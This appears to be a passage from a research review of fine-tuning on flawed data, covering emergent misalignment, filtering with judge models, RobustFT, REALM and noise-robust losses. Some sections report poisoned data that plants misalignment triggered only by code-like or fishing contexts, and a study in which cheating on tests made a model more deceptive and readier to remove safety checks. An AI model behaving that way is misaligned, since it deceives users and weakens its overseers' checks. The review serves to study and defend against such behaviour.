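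Subject matter alone does not explain the difference. Vetter and colleagues searched a million web documents for the ones that most strongly activated the components linked to misalignment, and found stories about villains and domination. Fine-tuning on these documents did not reliably cause emergent misalignment, but fine-tuning on the same content did once a model had rewritten it as pairs of instructions and responses. Either the format or the model's phrasing must matter, but the experiments do not fully separate the two.

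Other unwanted traits spread less widely. Wang and colleagues also fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 examples of cheating on programming tasks, such as hard-coding the expected test outputs. The model scored zero for misalignment on the main test, but it became more deceptive in related ways, such as confidently answering questions that required a tool it did not have, and more willing to remove safety checks that slowed down its task.

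### Diluting bad data with good

If misalignment appears only above some share of bad data, a developer could try to prevent it by adding good data. In *Conditional misalignment*, Dubiński, Betley and colleagues (2026) tested both this remedy and inoculation prompting, which adds a request for the unwanted behaviour to the training prompts. They mixed the original insecure code with ordinary chat responses written by GPT-4.1, and fine-tuned GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 on the mixtures.

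Diluting the insecure code appeared to work very well. On eight standard questions, such as "How do I make a quick buck?", GPT-4o gave misaligned answers less than 0.4% of the time with every mixture that contained up to 90% insecure code. For GPT-4.1, the rate stayed below 2.1%.

The researchers then asked the same eight questions with an added instruction to write the answer inside a Python template, which made the prompts look more like the training data. With 20% insecure code in the mixture, 22.3% of GPT-4o's answers and 31.2% of GPT-4.1's were misaligned. With 90% insecure code, the rates were 25.0% and 43.3%, so cutting the bad share from 90% to 20% made almost no difference for GPT-4o. Some misalignment remained even with 5% insecure code. GPT-4o without fine-tuning gave no misaligned answers to these prompts.

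#### Why dilution can hide the flaw

The SFT objective helps explain this result. Suppose a fifth of the examples are insecure code and the rest are harmless chat. Every programming prompt in the dataset still comes with an insecure response, so the policy that maximises likelihood writes insecure code for all programming prompts and chats harmlessly otherwise. Adding more chat does not change that. The addition problems with the forgotten carry had the same structure.

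A model can give a malicious answer to a question about making money merely because the question asks for a Python string, which the training objective does not predict. Dubiński and colleagues suggest that fine-tuning both shifts a model's general tendencies and teaches it tendencies tied to particular contexts. Good data counteracts the general shift, but the behaviour tied to code-like contexts can survive, and it is as broad as ordinary emergent misalignment.

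The good and bad examples don't need to look very different for this to happen. In another experiment, the researchers trained models on recipes in which every fish dish contained a poisonous ingredient and every other dish was safe. When 20% of the recipes were poisoned, GPT-4o gave no misaligned answers to the standard questions. But 8.7% of its answers were misaligned when the user mentioned being bored on a fishing trip, and 4.3% were misaligned when the user asked about making a quick buck in the maritime industry. GPT-4.1 was more susceptible and gave some misaligned answers to the standard questions too, even when only 10% of the recipes were poisoned.

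Correct responses to the same kind of prompt should dilute bad data better than chat examples do, because they compete directly with the bad responses. Wang and colleagues diluted insecure code with secure code, but they tested the mixtures only on standard questions. On those questions, secure code looked less effective, with mild misalignment at 75% bad data, whereas the chat mixtures showed almost none at 90%. The two studies used different questions and graders, but chat examples resemble the test questions more closely than secure code does, which may be why they improved the scores so much.

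#### Adding good data afterwards

A developer can also fine-tune a damaged model on good data. Wang and colleagues found that about 120 examples of secure code reduced misalignment to 0.1% in a model that insecure code had made misaligned. A similar amount of good health advice reduced it to 0.5%, but the resulting model was more likely to write insecure code than the one retrained on secure code. Unrelated good data seems to suppress the spread of bad behaviour better than it removes the original flaw.

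In a similar experiment by Dubiński and colleagues, training GPT-4o on 10,000 ordinary chat examples after the bad data brought its rate close to zero on the standard questions. With the Python template, the rate was 0.41%, mostly from two of the eight questions. That is far below the 22.3% that remained when good and bad data were mixed, which suggests that good data may work better after the bad data than alongside it. The comparison is rough because the two procedures used different amounts of data.

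Overall rates can also hide differences between questions. On one question, which offered the model a single wish, misaligned answers were most common at an intermediate share of insecure code and became rarer as that share increased. To check this, the researchers trained six models at each of three shares, and the confidence intervals at the peak and the trough did not overlap.

This kind of problem is difficult to test for. The Python template works as a test because the researchers knew that the bad examples were code. A developer who doesn't know what the bad examples have in common would have to guess which prompts to try. Ouyang and colleagues, for example, found no harmful answers when they asked their code models general questions, even when 90% of the training data was bad. They did not try prompts that looked like code, so those models may have had the same hidden problem.

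### Wrong answers that still help

Some demonstrations with wrong answers improve a model. Chandra and colleagues had a 27-billion-parameter Gemma model attempt mathematics and programming problems, and sorted its solutions by whether the final answer was correct. They then fine-tuned smaller models on the correct solutions, the incorrect ones, or human-written ones.

On GSM8K, a set of school-level word problems, a 2-billion-parameter Gemma model reached 29% accuracy after training on human solutions, 38% after training on the larger model's right solutions and 40% after training on its wrong ones. An 8-billion-parameter Llama model reached 39%, 58% and 59% after the same three kinds of training. On harder problems from the MATH dataset, the Gemma model reached 17% with human solutions, 23% with the larger model's right solutions and 19% with its wrong ones.

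One of the researchers' two explanations is that the larger model's solutions are easier to learn from because they resemble what the small models would write themselves. To test this, they had the larger model paraphrase the human solutions without changing the reasoning. Training on the paraphrases instead of the originals raised the small Gemma model's accuracy on MATH from 17% to 20%, and a 9-billion-parameter version's from 30% to 37%. In the example they print, though, only the paraphrase states the final answer in the format the prompt requests, so some of the gain may come from formatting.

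The other explanation is that a wrong final answer often follows mostly sound reasoning. The researchers read ten of the larger Gemma model's wrong solutions and judged that six had only minor problems. Of ten solutions with the right answer, four used bad reasoning and reached it by luck. In one, the model counted the same combinations of school courses several times and still got the correct total of nine. Sorting by final answer is therefore a poor way to separate good reasoning from bad.

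To test the effect of bad reasoning, the researchers asked the larger model for completely flawed solutions, such as one that scaled a lemonade recipe by multiplying by the square root of the number of lemons. They mixed these with correct solutions and trained the small Gemma model on the mixture. Its accuracy on MATH was 23% with no flawed solutions, 18% with a quarter flawed, 14% with half, 12% with three-quarters and 8% when all were flawed. Without any fine-tuning, it scored 12%. At the start of training, the flawed solutions were about as predictable to the model as the correct ones, so the drop in accuracy comes from the bad reasoning rather than an unfamiliar style.

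The benefit of wrong answers has limits. On Countdown, a puzzle about combining given numbers to hit a target, the small Gemma model reached 16% after training on wrong solutions and 36% after training on right ones. A Qwen model that already solved 53% of the MATH problems gained nothing from the wrong solutions. The headline scores are also each model's best at any point in training. For Llama on MATH, wrong solutions had a higher best score than human ones, 23% to 19%, but scored lower on average over the whole run, 15% to 17%.

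Wrong solutions by a capable model can be better training data than correct human solutions in an unfamiliar style, but correct solutions by the same model are usually better still.

### Which flaws hurt most

The studies use different models and measures, so they support only a rough ranking. Errors in the training prompts do the least harm, at least when users' own prompts are clean. Isolated slips in otherwise sound responses come next, and can do less harm than an unfamiliar writing style. Scattered wrong responses are often tolerable when they make up 20% of the data, but at 40% their effect becomes hard to predict, especially when there are few possible answers.

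Responses that are wrong throughout do more damage, because the model has nothing sound to learn from them. The damage from a given share of bad demonstrations depends on the model and the task. When a quarter of the demonstrations gave obviously wrong advice, GPT-4o's bad answers barely increased, but when a quarter contained completely flawed mathematics, the small Gemma model's accuracy fell by about a fifth. GPT-4o could already answer nearly all of its questions before fine-tuning, whereas the Gemma model needed the demonstrations to learn the task.

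Demonstrations of an assistant giving harmful responses are the most dangerous, because their effects spread to subjects outside the training data and may not show up in standard tests. Subtly harmful responses are worse for a developer than obviously harmful ones, because they cause at least as much emergent misalignment in most of the comparisons and are more likely to get past whoever checks the data. Nearly all of this evidence comes from bad examples that models wrote on request, so it applies more directly to synthetic data and deliberate poisoning than to ordinary mistakes by human annotators.

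## Finding untrustworthy demonstrations and annotators

A developer can look for bad demonstrations in a dataset by having a second model grade each response, or by having it answer the same prompts and comparing its answers with the originals. If the dataset records who wrote each response, the developer can also see which annotators make the most mistakes.

### Filtering with a judge model

The simplest filter scores every demonstration and drops the worst. Two projects from 2023 made the idea popular. For LIMA, Chunting Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 1,000 carefully chosen examples. Users preferred it to models trained on noisier datasets ten times larger, according to *Large-Scale Data Selection for Instruction Tuning* (Ivison, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). For AlpaGasus, Lichang Chen and colleagues automated the selection by having ChatGPT grade each example and keeping those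 that scored above a threshold.

Judge models also make mistakes. In one example from *Improving Data Efficiency via Curating LLM-Driven Rating Systems* (Pang, Wei and colleagues, 2024), GPT-4 gave full marks to a response denying that Donald Trump had been shot in 2024, while a human reader gave it the lowest mark. Pang and colleagues also had three models rate 300,000 examples from 0 to 5. The two smallest models gave a large share of the examples a 3, so a score threshold cannot separate those examples.

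Even a very strict threshold can let bad examples through. *DKL* (2026) used a 70-billion-parameter Llama model to rate question-and-answer pairs from 1 to 10, and kept only those rated 10. This removed about 31% of all the pairs, but only 71% of those that people had marked as ill-formed. The pairs were test questions, but a filter for training data could fail in the same way.

A judge can also agree with people fairly well overall and still be poor at telling a good response from a bad one. Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, tested a judge on 5,000 prompts with four responses each. Its scores had a correlation of 0.47 with the reference scores overall, but only 0.27 among responses to the same prompt. Picking the response the judge scored highest achieved 21% of the improvement over random choice that a perfect choice would have achieved.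 Much of the overall agreement came from differences between prompts, so a filter built on such a judge may drop demonstrations with awkward prompts and keep bad responses to easy ones. When Landesberg had the judge compare two responses directly, that share rose to 61%. But most fine-tuning datasets have only one response per prompt, so a developer would first have to generate a second.

Pang and colleagues tried to correct the scores instead. They represented each example as a vector and assumed that an example and its nearest neighbours deserve the same score. They used disagreements between neighbours to estimate how often the judge gives, say, a 5 to an example that deserves a 2. After correcting suspicious scores, they selected 10,000 of the 300,000 examples, favouring unusual ones. A model trained on these did better than one trained on the full set. The method will miss a mistake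 that the judge makes on a whole group of similar examples, because their scores will agree.

### Whether selection beats a random sample

A filtered subset needs to beat a random sample of the same size, not just the full dataset, because a random subset sometimes beats the full dataset too. *Instruction Data Selection via Answer Divergence* (2026) reports results for random samples of 10,000 examples from three collections of 52,000 to 100,000. One model scored 0.7 to 2.7 points higher after training on the random sample than on the full collection. Another scored 1.1 to 1.6 points lower.

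Many filters do no better than random selection on large datasets. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested methods in which a model scores its own training data, and almost none clearly beat a random sample. Ivison and colleagues then tested selection from a pool of 5.8 million examples. They chose 326,000 with each method, fine-tuned Llama 2 7B on each selection, and averaged its scores on seven benchmarks. A random sample balanced across data sources averaged 47.5. Choosing the examples the base model predicted least well gave 36.6, and a more elaborate measure of difficulty gave 35.7.

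The best method in that study, RDS+, scored 50.9, about the same as training on the entire pool. RDS+ compares the model's internal representation of each example with its representations of a few sample questions from the target tasks. It therefore selects for relevance and could accept a wrong answer to a relevant question. Neither study tested a judge model like the one in AlpaGasus, which Xia and colleagues considered too expensive for datasets of this size.

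*A Critical Look at Targeted Instruction Selection* (Nayak, Rodriguez-Diaz et al., 2026) tested methods for choosing between 500 and 10,000 fine-tuning examples to suit a particular task. Selection often beat random sampling when few examples were kept, but with more examples, random sampling matched or beat many popular methods. In some settings, even the best selection left the model no better than before fine-tuning.

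Those studies selected whole examples for usefulness. Guha, Marten and colleagues (2025) tested filters aimed at wrong answers while building *OpenThoughts*, a dataset of worked solutions in mathematics, code and science. They fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 31,600 examples for each variant. Their filters included having a model verify each answer and keeping answers on which several attempts agreed. None improved results significantly. This fits Chandra and colleagues' finding that solutions with wrong final answers often contain mostly sound reasoning.

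The choice of questions mattered much more. The model's average score on coding benchmarks ranged from 7.0 to 27.5 depending on where the coding questions came from, even though the same teacher model wrote all the answers. Filtering can also make a dataset worse by reducing its variety. *OpenMMReasoner* (2025), a paper on a model that reasons about images and text, tried removing very short examples and selecting examples by difficulty. Both filters lowered performance, which the paper attributes to less variety in the answers.

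Researchers disagree about what makes an example good. Xia and colleagues conclude that variety matters more than quality. *Unifying Data, Memory, and Compute Efficiency in LLM training* (Schmidt, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that ranks complexity first and quality second, with variety serving mainly to prevent overfitting.

These results are discouraging for the use of filters to raise benchmark scores, but they are weaker evidence about whether filters protect against seriously bad data. The pools came from collections that people had assembled to train good models, so they contained few harmful examples. Removing a few thousand pieces of dangerous advice from such a pool might be worthwhile even if it hardly changed a mathematics score.

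### RobustFT: checking and relabelling

Luo, Luo and colleagues (2024), in *RobustFT*, worked with datasets in which a large share of the answers were wrong. In their method, the model that will be fine-tuned also checks the demonstrations, and the method tries to repair suspect ones before discarding any.

Suppose the dataset gives B as the answer to a multiple-choice question. The model first answers the question directly. It then answers again after reasoning step by step and reviewing and revising that reasoning over several rounds. A checker compares both answers with B. If all three are consistent, the example goes into a trusted set. Otherwise it goes into a suspect set.

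For each suspect example, the method finds the trusted examples with the most similar questions, puts them in the prompt as worked examples, and has the model answer again. A review step then combines this answer with the model's earlier reasoned one to produce a new label, without using the original label.

The method then ranks the relabelled examples by the model's confidence in the answer it gave when shown worked examples, measured as the average of −log p over the answer's tokens (lower means more confident), and discards the less confident half. The developer fine-tunes the model on the trusted set and the remaining relabelled examples.

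Luo and colleagues corrupted 30%, 50% or 70% of the training answers in five datasets. MMLU and ARC test general knowledge, PubMedQA covers biomedical research, Drop requires reading and arithmetic, and FPB asks about the sentiment of financial news. The table shows the accuracy of Llama 3.1 8B. Where the noise level matters, it lists the results for 30%, 50% and 70% in that order. "Own answers" means that the researchers trained the model on answers it generated instead of the dataset's answers.

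| Dataset | No fine-tuning | Ordinary SFT | Own answers | RobustFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MMLU | 65.3 | 59.5 / 47.5 / 37.3 | 64.7 | 68.2 / 68.0 / 67.6 |
| ARC | 82.7 | 70.7 / 61.7 / 47.5 | 82.1 | 84.9 / 84.7 / 84.1 |
| PubMedQA | 72.0 | 66.4 / 36.7 / 32.8 | 71.8 | 75.8 / 75.6 / 75.0 |
| Drop | 87.2 | 85.3 / 78.6 / 66.4 | 86.8 | 90.3 / 88.5 / 87.9 |
| FPB | 75.5 | 79.7 / 58.4 / 34.9 | 82.8 | 84.4 / 80.5 / 76.2 |

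RobustFT beat ordinary SFT by a wide margin on every dataset, except on Drop and FPB at the lowest noise level, where the gap was about five points. Classical algorithms for learning from noisy labels work only when fewer than half the labels are wrong, according to *Analyzing the Effect of Noise in LLM Fine-tuning*. RobustFT still worked at 70% noise because the model could answer most of the questions before fine-tuning.

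For the same reason, the comparison with ordinary SFT overstates the method's benefit. On MMLU, raising the noise from 30% to 70% lowered RobustFT's score by only 0.6 points, which suggests that it learned little from the dataset's answers. On the first four datasets, it scored at most 3.8 points higher than the model without fine-tuning. On FPB, where the model had more to learn from fine-tuning, the model trained on its own answers did better than RobustFT at 50% and 70% noise. Luo and colleagues also report the last FPB score as 73.2 in a second table. They do not include a model trained on fully correct answers, so it is unclear how much of the possible gain RobustFT recovered.

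Luo and colleagues removed one component at a time to see which mattered. Without the checker, accuracy at 30% noise fell to 65.3 on MMLU and 82.7 on ARC, the same scores as the model without fine-tuning. Keeping all the relabelled examples instead of only the half with higher confidence lowered the MMLU score from 68.2 to 65.7. Removing the review step lowered accuracy by only 0.2 points. Most of the benefit therefore came from deciding which examples to trust and which to discard.

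The researchers also tried having the model select the good examples itself. They say this did worse than ordinary SFT and conclude that language models cannot identify noise without additional mechanisms. But in their results, self-selection fell well short of RobustFT while beating ordinary SFT in nine of the 15 combinations of dataset and noise level and losing in five. On ARC with 70% noise, it scored 62.6, compared with 47.5 for ordinary SFT.

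All five datasets have short answers that are easy to compare. Two good responses to "write a cover letter" would share few sentences, so comparing them would require judging whether they were equally good, and that judgment would be subject to the weaknesses of judge models.

### When the checker shares the annotators' errors

RobustFT treats agreement between a checker and the annotators as evidence that an answer is correct. Suppose annotators answer 1,000 four-option questions and get 200 wrong. For simplicity, suppose the checker gives one answer per question and is also wrong 20% of the time. If its errors are independent of the annotators', it will be wrong on about 40 of the 200 bad examples and pick the same wrong option on about 13. The trusted set, where the two agree, then contains about 640 correct answers and 13 wrong ones, so filtering cuts the error rate from 20% to about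 2%.

Now suppose the checker has the same misconceptions as the annotators and gets the same 200 questions wrong in the same way. It agrees with every answer, so all 200 wrong answers enter the trusted set and the dataset appears to have no errors. For example, annotators with an old textbook might write that US patents go to whoever invented something first, and the checker might have learned the same outdated rule from old web pages. RobustFT would trust that answer and could then use it as a worked example when relabelling other patent questions, which would spread the error.

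The reverse can happen when the annotators know more than the model. If a specialist gives the right answer and the model confidently gives a wrong one, RobustFT marks the specialist's answer as suspect, replaces it with the model's, and may keep the replacement because the model was confident. In the example with independent errors, 160 correct answers would be marked as suspect, and these are the demonstrations the model could learn the most from.

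Luo and colleagues tested only artificially added errors, not errors that the model itself tends to make. A checking model may miss errors of the second kind. This risk is greatest for model-written demonstrations, because a checker from the same family as the model that wrote them probably makes many of the same errors. A checker with different training, or a source such as a calculator or a current statute book, gives more independent evidence.

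### REALM: learning whom to trust

*REALM* uses the identity of the person who chose each label. It applies to tasks with a fixed set of K possible answers, such as marking a comment as toxic, neutral or healthy. Sajjad Ghiasvand and colleagues, who developed it, model each label as coming either from someone who answers as the language model would or from someone who guesses at random:

$$P(\text{label}\mid x,i)=b_i\,P_{\text{model}}(\text{label}\mid x)+\frac{1-b_i}{K}$$

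Here b_i, a number between 0 and 1, is the learned reliability of annotator i. When b_i is 1, the formula gives ordinary SFT on the K answers, and when it is 0, the annotator's labels have no effect on the model. Training adjusts the model and all the b_i together to maximize the probability of the observed labels. It uses no known correct answers or prior ratings of the annotators.

To see how a low b_i protects the model, write p for the probability that the model gives to the annotator's label. Ordinary SFT raises that label's logit with a force of 1 − p. Under REALM, the force is

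$$\frac{b_i\,p}{b_i\,p+(1-b_i)/K}\,(1-p)$$

The fraction is the probability, according to the formula, that the label came from judgement rather than a guess. Suppose there are four options and the model gives the annotator's label a probability of 0.1, so that ordinary SFT would exert a pull of 0.9. For an annotator with b = 0.9, the fraction is 0.09/(0.09 + 0.025), or 0.78, and the pull is 0.70. For one with b = 0.1, the fraction is 0.01/(0.01 + 0.225), or 0.04, and the pull is 0.04. The trusted annotator's label therefore pulls about 18 times as hard. The fraction also shrinks when p is small, so even a trusted annotator has less influence when the model gives their label a very low probability.

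The same objective also trains the reliabilities b_i. Raising b_i makes an annotator's label more probable when the model's probability for that label, p, is above 1/K, and less probable when p is below 1/K. With four options, b_i therefore rises each time p is above 25% and falls each time it is below. An annotator's b_i grows if they agree with the model more often than a guesser would, and the model learns mostly from annotators whose b_i is high.

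#### Results with real annotators

Ghiasvand and colleagues tested REALM on four datasets that record who chose each label. For WikiAttack, crowd workers judged whether comments on Wikipedia talk pages were personal attacks. Annotators sorted similar comments into three classes for WikiToxicity, marked film reviews as positive or negative for SentPolarity, and assigned one of seven emotions to Reddit comments for GoEmotions. The researchers fine-tuned Flan-T5, an older Google language model, and scored it against expert or other trusted labels.

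When several people had labelled an item, the researchers also tried combining their labels before ordinary SFT. Majority vote keeps the most common label. The Dawid-Skene method, from 1979, estimates how often each annotator mistakes one answer for another, for every pair of answers. It alternates between guessing the true labels from these error rates and recalculating the error rates from the guesses. The table shows accuracy for the 250-million-parameter model.

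| Dataset | One label per item: SFT | One label per item: REALM | All labels: SFT | All labels: majority vote | All labels: Dawid-Skene | All labels: REALM |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WikiAttack | 84.7 | 92.4 | 84.6 | 84.9 | 91.6 | 93.5 |
| WikiToxicity | 63.7 | 67.8 | 70.8 | 66.6 | 69.9 | 73.1 |
| SentPolarity | 84.2 | 87.0 | 88.2 | 86.7 | 88.6 | 89.3 |
| GoEmotions | 62.1 | 62.5 | 61.3 | 61.6 | 60.6 | 61.5 |

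REALM's largest gain, from 84.7% to 92.4%, came on WikiAttack with one label per item. A model trained on trusted labels reached 96.3%. Voting and Dawid-Skene can't help when each item has only one label.

The gains are probably larger than a typical project would see. The researchers kept only the annotators who agreed most and least with the trusted labels (150 of each for WikiAttack), which made good and bad annotators unusually easy to tell apart.

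REALM and ordinary SFT tied on GoEmotions, where trained raters of similar skill chose the labels. Training on trusted labels did better, reaching 70.2%. But the errors were spread evenly across the raters, so knowing who chose a label did little to help identify the wrong ones.

#### Why voting can make labels worse

Majority vote works when most annotators are usually right and their errors are independent, but it fails when unreliable annotators outnumber reliable ones. For example, three people might each label every item in a task with two options, with one right 90% of the time and the other two only 10%, as in the hardest of the researchers' simulated groups. About 37% of their labels would be correct, but the majority would be correct on only 17% of items, because the two unreliable annotators usually outvote the reliable one. Voting also deletes the losing label, so the training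 data no longer includes the disagreement.

The researchers simulated this situation with PIQA, a set of two-choice questions about everyday physics. Ordinary SFT on all the labels scored 48.1%, majority vote 39.3%, and REALM 64.8%. Real crowds can produce a milder form of the same effect, as they did on WikiToxicity.

Dawid-Skene did even worse on PIQA, at 35.1%. The two bad annotators agree with each other 82% of the time and with the good one 18% of the time. From the labels alone, this looks the same as two reliable annotators and one who is nearly always wrong. REALM can also draw on the text of the questions and some knowledge of physics from the model's earlier training.

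Dawid-Skene can beat REALM when the annotators are better. With three annotators who were right 90%, 50% and 10% of the time, it led on four of the five simulated datasets after 200 training steps, but REALM led on four of the five by 2,000 steps. The Dawid-Skene labels are fixed before training, so the model had time to memorise the errors left in them.

#### How well it recovers reliability

REALM's reliabilities ranked the simulated annotators correctly in every group of three and mostly correctly in groups of five and ten, but they don't equal the annotators' accuracies. Guesses are sometimes right, so even with a perfect model, an annotator with reliability b gives the right label with probability b + (1 − b)/K, where K is the number of options. With four options, an annotator who is right half the time should have a reliability of 0.33. REALM learned 0.33 for such an annotator on one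 four-option dataset, but 0.71 on another.

REALM recovered annotators' skill much less accurately when there were two options. An annotator who is right 90% of the time should have a b of 0.8, but REALM learned values between 0.28 and 0.44 on PIQA. Agreement with the model is weaker evidence of skill when there are only two answers. If the model gives a label a probability of 0.7, that is 3.5 times the chance of a guesser picking it from five options, but only 1.4 times the chance with two. The ranking still helped in practice on WikiAttack and SentPolarity, which both have two options.

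An annotator who is nearly always wrong on a two-choice task is very informative, because their labels would nearly always be right if reversed. REALM cannot use this information, because the lowest b it can assign is 0, at which it ignores their labels.

#### Systematic errors

REALM assumes that bad labels are random guesses, but it also beat ordinary SFT under other patterns of error. In one test, each annotator made errors by moving their own fixed number of places along the list of options from the right answer. Ghiasvand and colleagues report that REALM's average gain for the 250-million-parameter model fell from 10.5 points with random errors to 5.1 with these systematic ones. Part of that drop comes from how they generated the errors. PIQA has only two options, so moving two places leads back to the right answer, and one supposedly unreliable annotator was always right. Something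 similar happened on the three-option dataset. On the three datasets with four or five options, the average gain was about seven points with either kind of error.

In another test, every annotator's errors favoured the same wrong option, and REALM still gained about six points on those three datasets. However, one annotator in each group was right 90% of the time, and the model had some prior knowledge. REALM has no way to detect an error that most annotators share and the model also rates as plausible. The model's predictions would match those annotators' labels, so training would raise their estimated reliability and teach the model the error faster.

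The researchers also report that REALM helps larger models more. Its average gain in the hardest group with random errors was 6.7, 10.5 and 17.3 points for models of 80, 250 and 780 million parameters, all tiny by current standards. PIQA accounts for most of this trend, because ordinary SFT taught the largest model to choose the wrong option about three-quarters of the time. Without PIQA, the gains are 8.0, 8.3 and 9.0 points.

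#### Why it does not yet cover written responses

REALM needs a fixed list of answers and a record of who chose each one, and many datasets have neither. For example, the file of German contract translations described earlier has free-text responses and no translators' names.

The main obstacle is the assumption that careless annotators guess uniformly at random. A crowd worker who isn't paying attention may well pick an option at random, but a poor translator doesn't write random tokens. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, a uniform guesser has a 10^-250 chance of producing any particular 50-token response. A fluent mistranslation has a far higher probability under the language model, so the formula would count it as judgement rather than guessing and give it almost full weight. The researchers suggest replacing the uniform guesser with a suitable reference distribution over tokens, but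 they have not built one.

REALM also gives each annotator one reliability for a whole task, even though a translator might be excellent on leases and poor on patent licences. Ghiasvand and colleagues tested a version with a separate reliability for each annotator on each task, and it beat ordinary SFT in all 27 multi-task comparisons. The developer still has to divide the data into tasks in advance, and this version does not detect when an annotator struggles with only some items within a task.

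## Weighting tokens by the model's own probability

REALM treats a label as less reliable when the model gives it a low probability, and that part of its formula doesn't require knowing who chose the label. Several researchers have built the same rule into the loss, so that low-probability tokens in the demonstrations have less influence on training. This needs no outside judge and works on free text.

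### A family of losses

Let p be the probability that the model gives to a demonstrated token. Ordinary SFT minimises −log p, which belongs to a family of losses with one adjustable exponent, a:

$$L_a(p)=\frac{1-p^{a}}{a}$$

As a approaches 0, L_a approaches −log p. At a = 1 it is simply 1 − p. The derivative of L_a with respect to p is −p^(a−1), and the derivative of p with respect to the token's own logit is p(1 − p), so the pull on that logit is

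$$p^{a}(1-p)$$

This is the ordinary pull, 1 − p, multiplied by p^a. The table shows its size for a familiar, an uncertain and an implausible token.

| Loss | p = 0.9 | p = 0.5 | p = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log loss (a → 0) | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.99 |
| a = 0.7 | 0.093 | 0.31 | 0.039 |
| a = 1 | 0.09 | 0.25 | 0.0099 |

With a = 1, the implausible token pulls about a ninth as hard as the familiar one, instead of ten times as hard.

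The exponent a also changes what the model learns if training runs to the end. For a single choice and a < 1, the best model raises the demonstrators' probabilities to the power 1/(1 − a) and rescales them. This is the same as sampling an ideal SFT model at temperature 1 − a, so these losses make minority errors rarer and majority errors more common. At a = 1, the best model always gives the most common response.

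When a is above 1, the model's starting point matters too. Suppose a = 10 and 80% of the demonstrations give the good response. If the model initially gives that response less than about 46% of the time, training makes it even less common.

When a prompt's only demonstration is bad, every loss in the family is still lowest at p = 1, so a higher exponent only slows the model's progress towards the bad response.

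### From image labels to news headlines

The a = 1 loss comes from research on image classifiers, where it is known, up to a constant factor, as mean absolute error. Aritra Ghosh and colleagues had proved that random label errors do not change which classifier minimises it. With K possible labels, the values of 1 − p for all the labels always add up to K − 1. If a share η of the labels is wrong and the errors fall evenly on the other labels, the expected loss is

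$$\Big(1-\frac{\eta K}{K-1}\Big)(1-p_{\text{correct}})+\eta$$

The errors scale down the loss and add a constant, so the best classifier stays the same as long as the error rate η is below (K − 1)/K, where K is the number of classes. With ten classes, this holds for any error rate below 90%. The argument fails if the errors favour particular labels.

Zhang and Sabuncu (2018), in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*, found that networks trained poorly with this loss. On CIFAR-100, a collection of small photographs in 100 classes, accuracy never got beyond 38.3% in 2,000 passes through clean data, while log loss reached 39.9% after seven. An untrained network gives every class a probability of about 0.01, so at a = 1 nearly every example changes the network very little. They therefore proposed the whole family, which they called generalised cross-entropy,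 and used a = 0.7 in most of their experiments.

With 40% random label noise, the a = 0.7 loss raised accuracy from 81.9% to 87.1% on CIFAR-10, which has ten classes, and from 48.2% to 61.8% on CIFAR-100. It did worse than log loss when Zhang and Sabuncu made systematic errors in the CIFAR-10 labels. They relabelled 40% of the trucks as cars, swapped 40% of the cats and dogs, and did the same with other similar classes. Accuracy was 76.7% with their loss and 80.1% with log loss. They suspect that the network became confident in the wrong labels because the classes look alike. A version of their loss that ignored every label with a probability of 0.5 or less reached 82.3%.

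Loss truncation applies a similar cut-off to text. Kang and Hashimoto (2020), in *Improved Natural Language Generation via Loss Truncation*, trained a model to write headlines from news articles. They read 300 headlines in the dataset and found that 35% contained facts missing from the article, such as the day of the week. Training on such headlines teaches a model to invent facts. The headlines with added facts had an average log loss of 34.3, compared with 20.5 for the rest.

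Their method first trains on everything, because an untrained model's losses are a poor guide to which examples are bad. It then keeps a running estimate of the distribution of losses and skips the examples with the highest losses. Kang and Hashimoto skipped 60% of examples. If the 300 headlines were typical, at least two-fifths of the skipped examples were sound.

Readers rated the factual accuracy of the resulting headlines at 3.79, against 3.51 for the best conventional method and 3.63 for the human headlines. Truncation was only part of the reason, because the researchers also sampled many headlines for each article and chose from the most likely tenth. They did not report a factual rating for the truncated model without this step.

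### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, arrived at the a = 1 loss from reinforcement learning. The policy-gradient method samples responses from the model, scores each with a reward r, and moves the parameters in the direction

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\big]$$

For a demonstration y*, SFT moves them in the direction ∇log π(y*|x), with no sampling. The same quantity can be written as an average over the model's own samples:

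$$\nabla\log\pi(y^{*}\mid x)=\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi(\cdot\mid x)}\left[\frac{\mathbf{1}[y=y^{*}]}{\pi(y\mid x)}\,\nabla\log\pi(y\mid x)\right]$$

The term 1[y = y*] is 1 when a sample matches the demonstration exactly and 0 otherwise. The model samples y* with probability π(y*|x), so dividing by that probability cancels it and leaves the SFT gradient. SFT can therefore be seen as policy-gradient training with a reward of 1/π(y*|x) for reproducing the demonstration. The reward is 1.1 when the model already gives the demonstration a probability of 0.9, and 100 when it gives 0.01. Wu and colleagues blame this reward for unstable training and poor generalisation. Their method, Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT), multiplies this reward by the probability, which makes it 1 for every demonstration.

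In practice they apply the correction to each token:

$$L_{\mathrm{DFT}}=-\sum_t \mathrm{sg}(p_t)\,\log p_t$$

Here sg means that training treats p_t as a constant when computing the gradient. The gradient of each term is then −p∇log p, which equals −∇p, so DFT is the a = 1 loss. Without sg, the loss would be −p log p, and minimising it would make any demonstrated token with probability below 0.37 less likely.

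The derivation is correct, but it does not show that the 1/π weight is a mistake, because that weight makes SFT match the demonstrators' distribution. The derivation also applies the new weight to whole responses. When Wu and colleagues tried this, a 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen maths model scored 15.8, compared with 15.9 before training and 31.6 with a separate weight for each token. Whole-response probabilities are too small to be useful weights. For example, a 200-token solution with a probability of 0.95 at each token has a probability of about 0.00004.

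Wu and colleagues trained five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a public collection of math problems. The table shows average accuracy on five math benchmarks.

| Model | Before training | SFT | DFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath 7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math 7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

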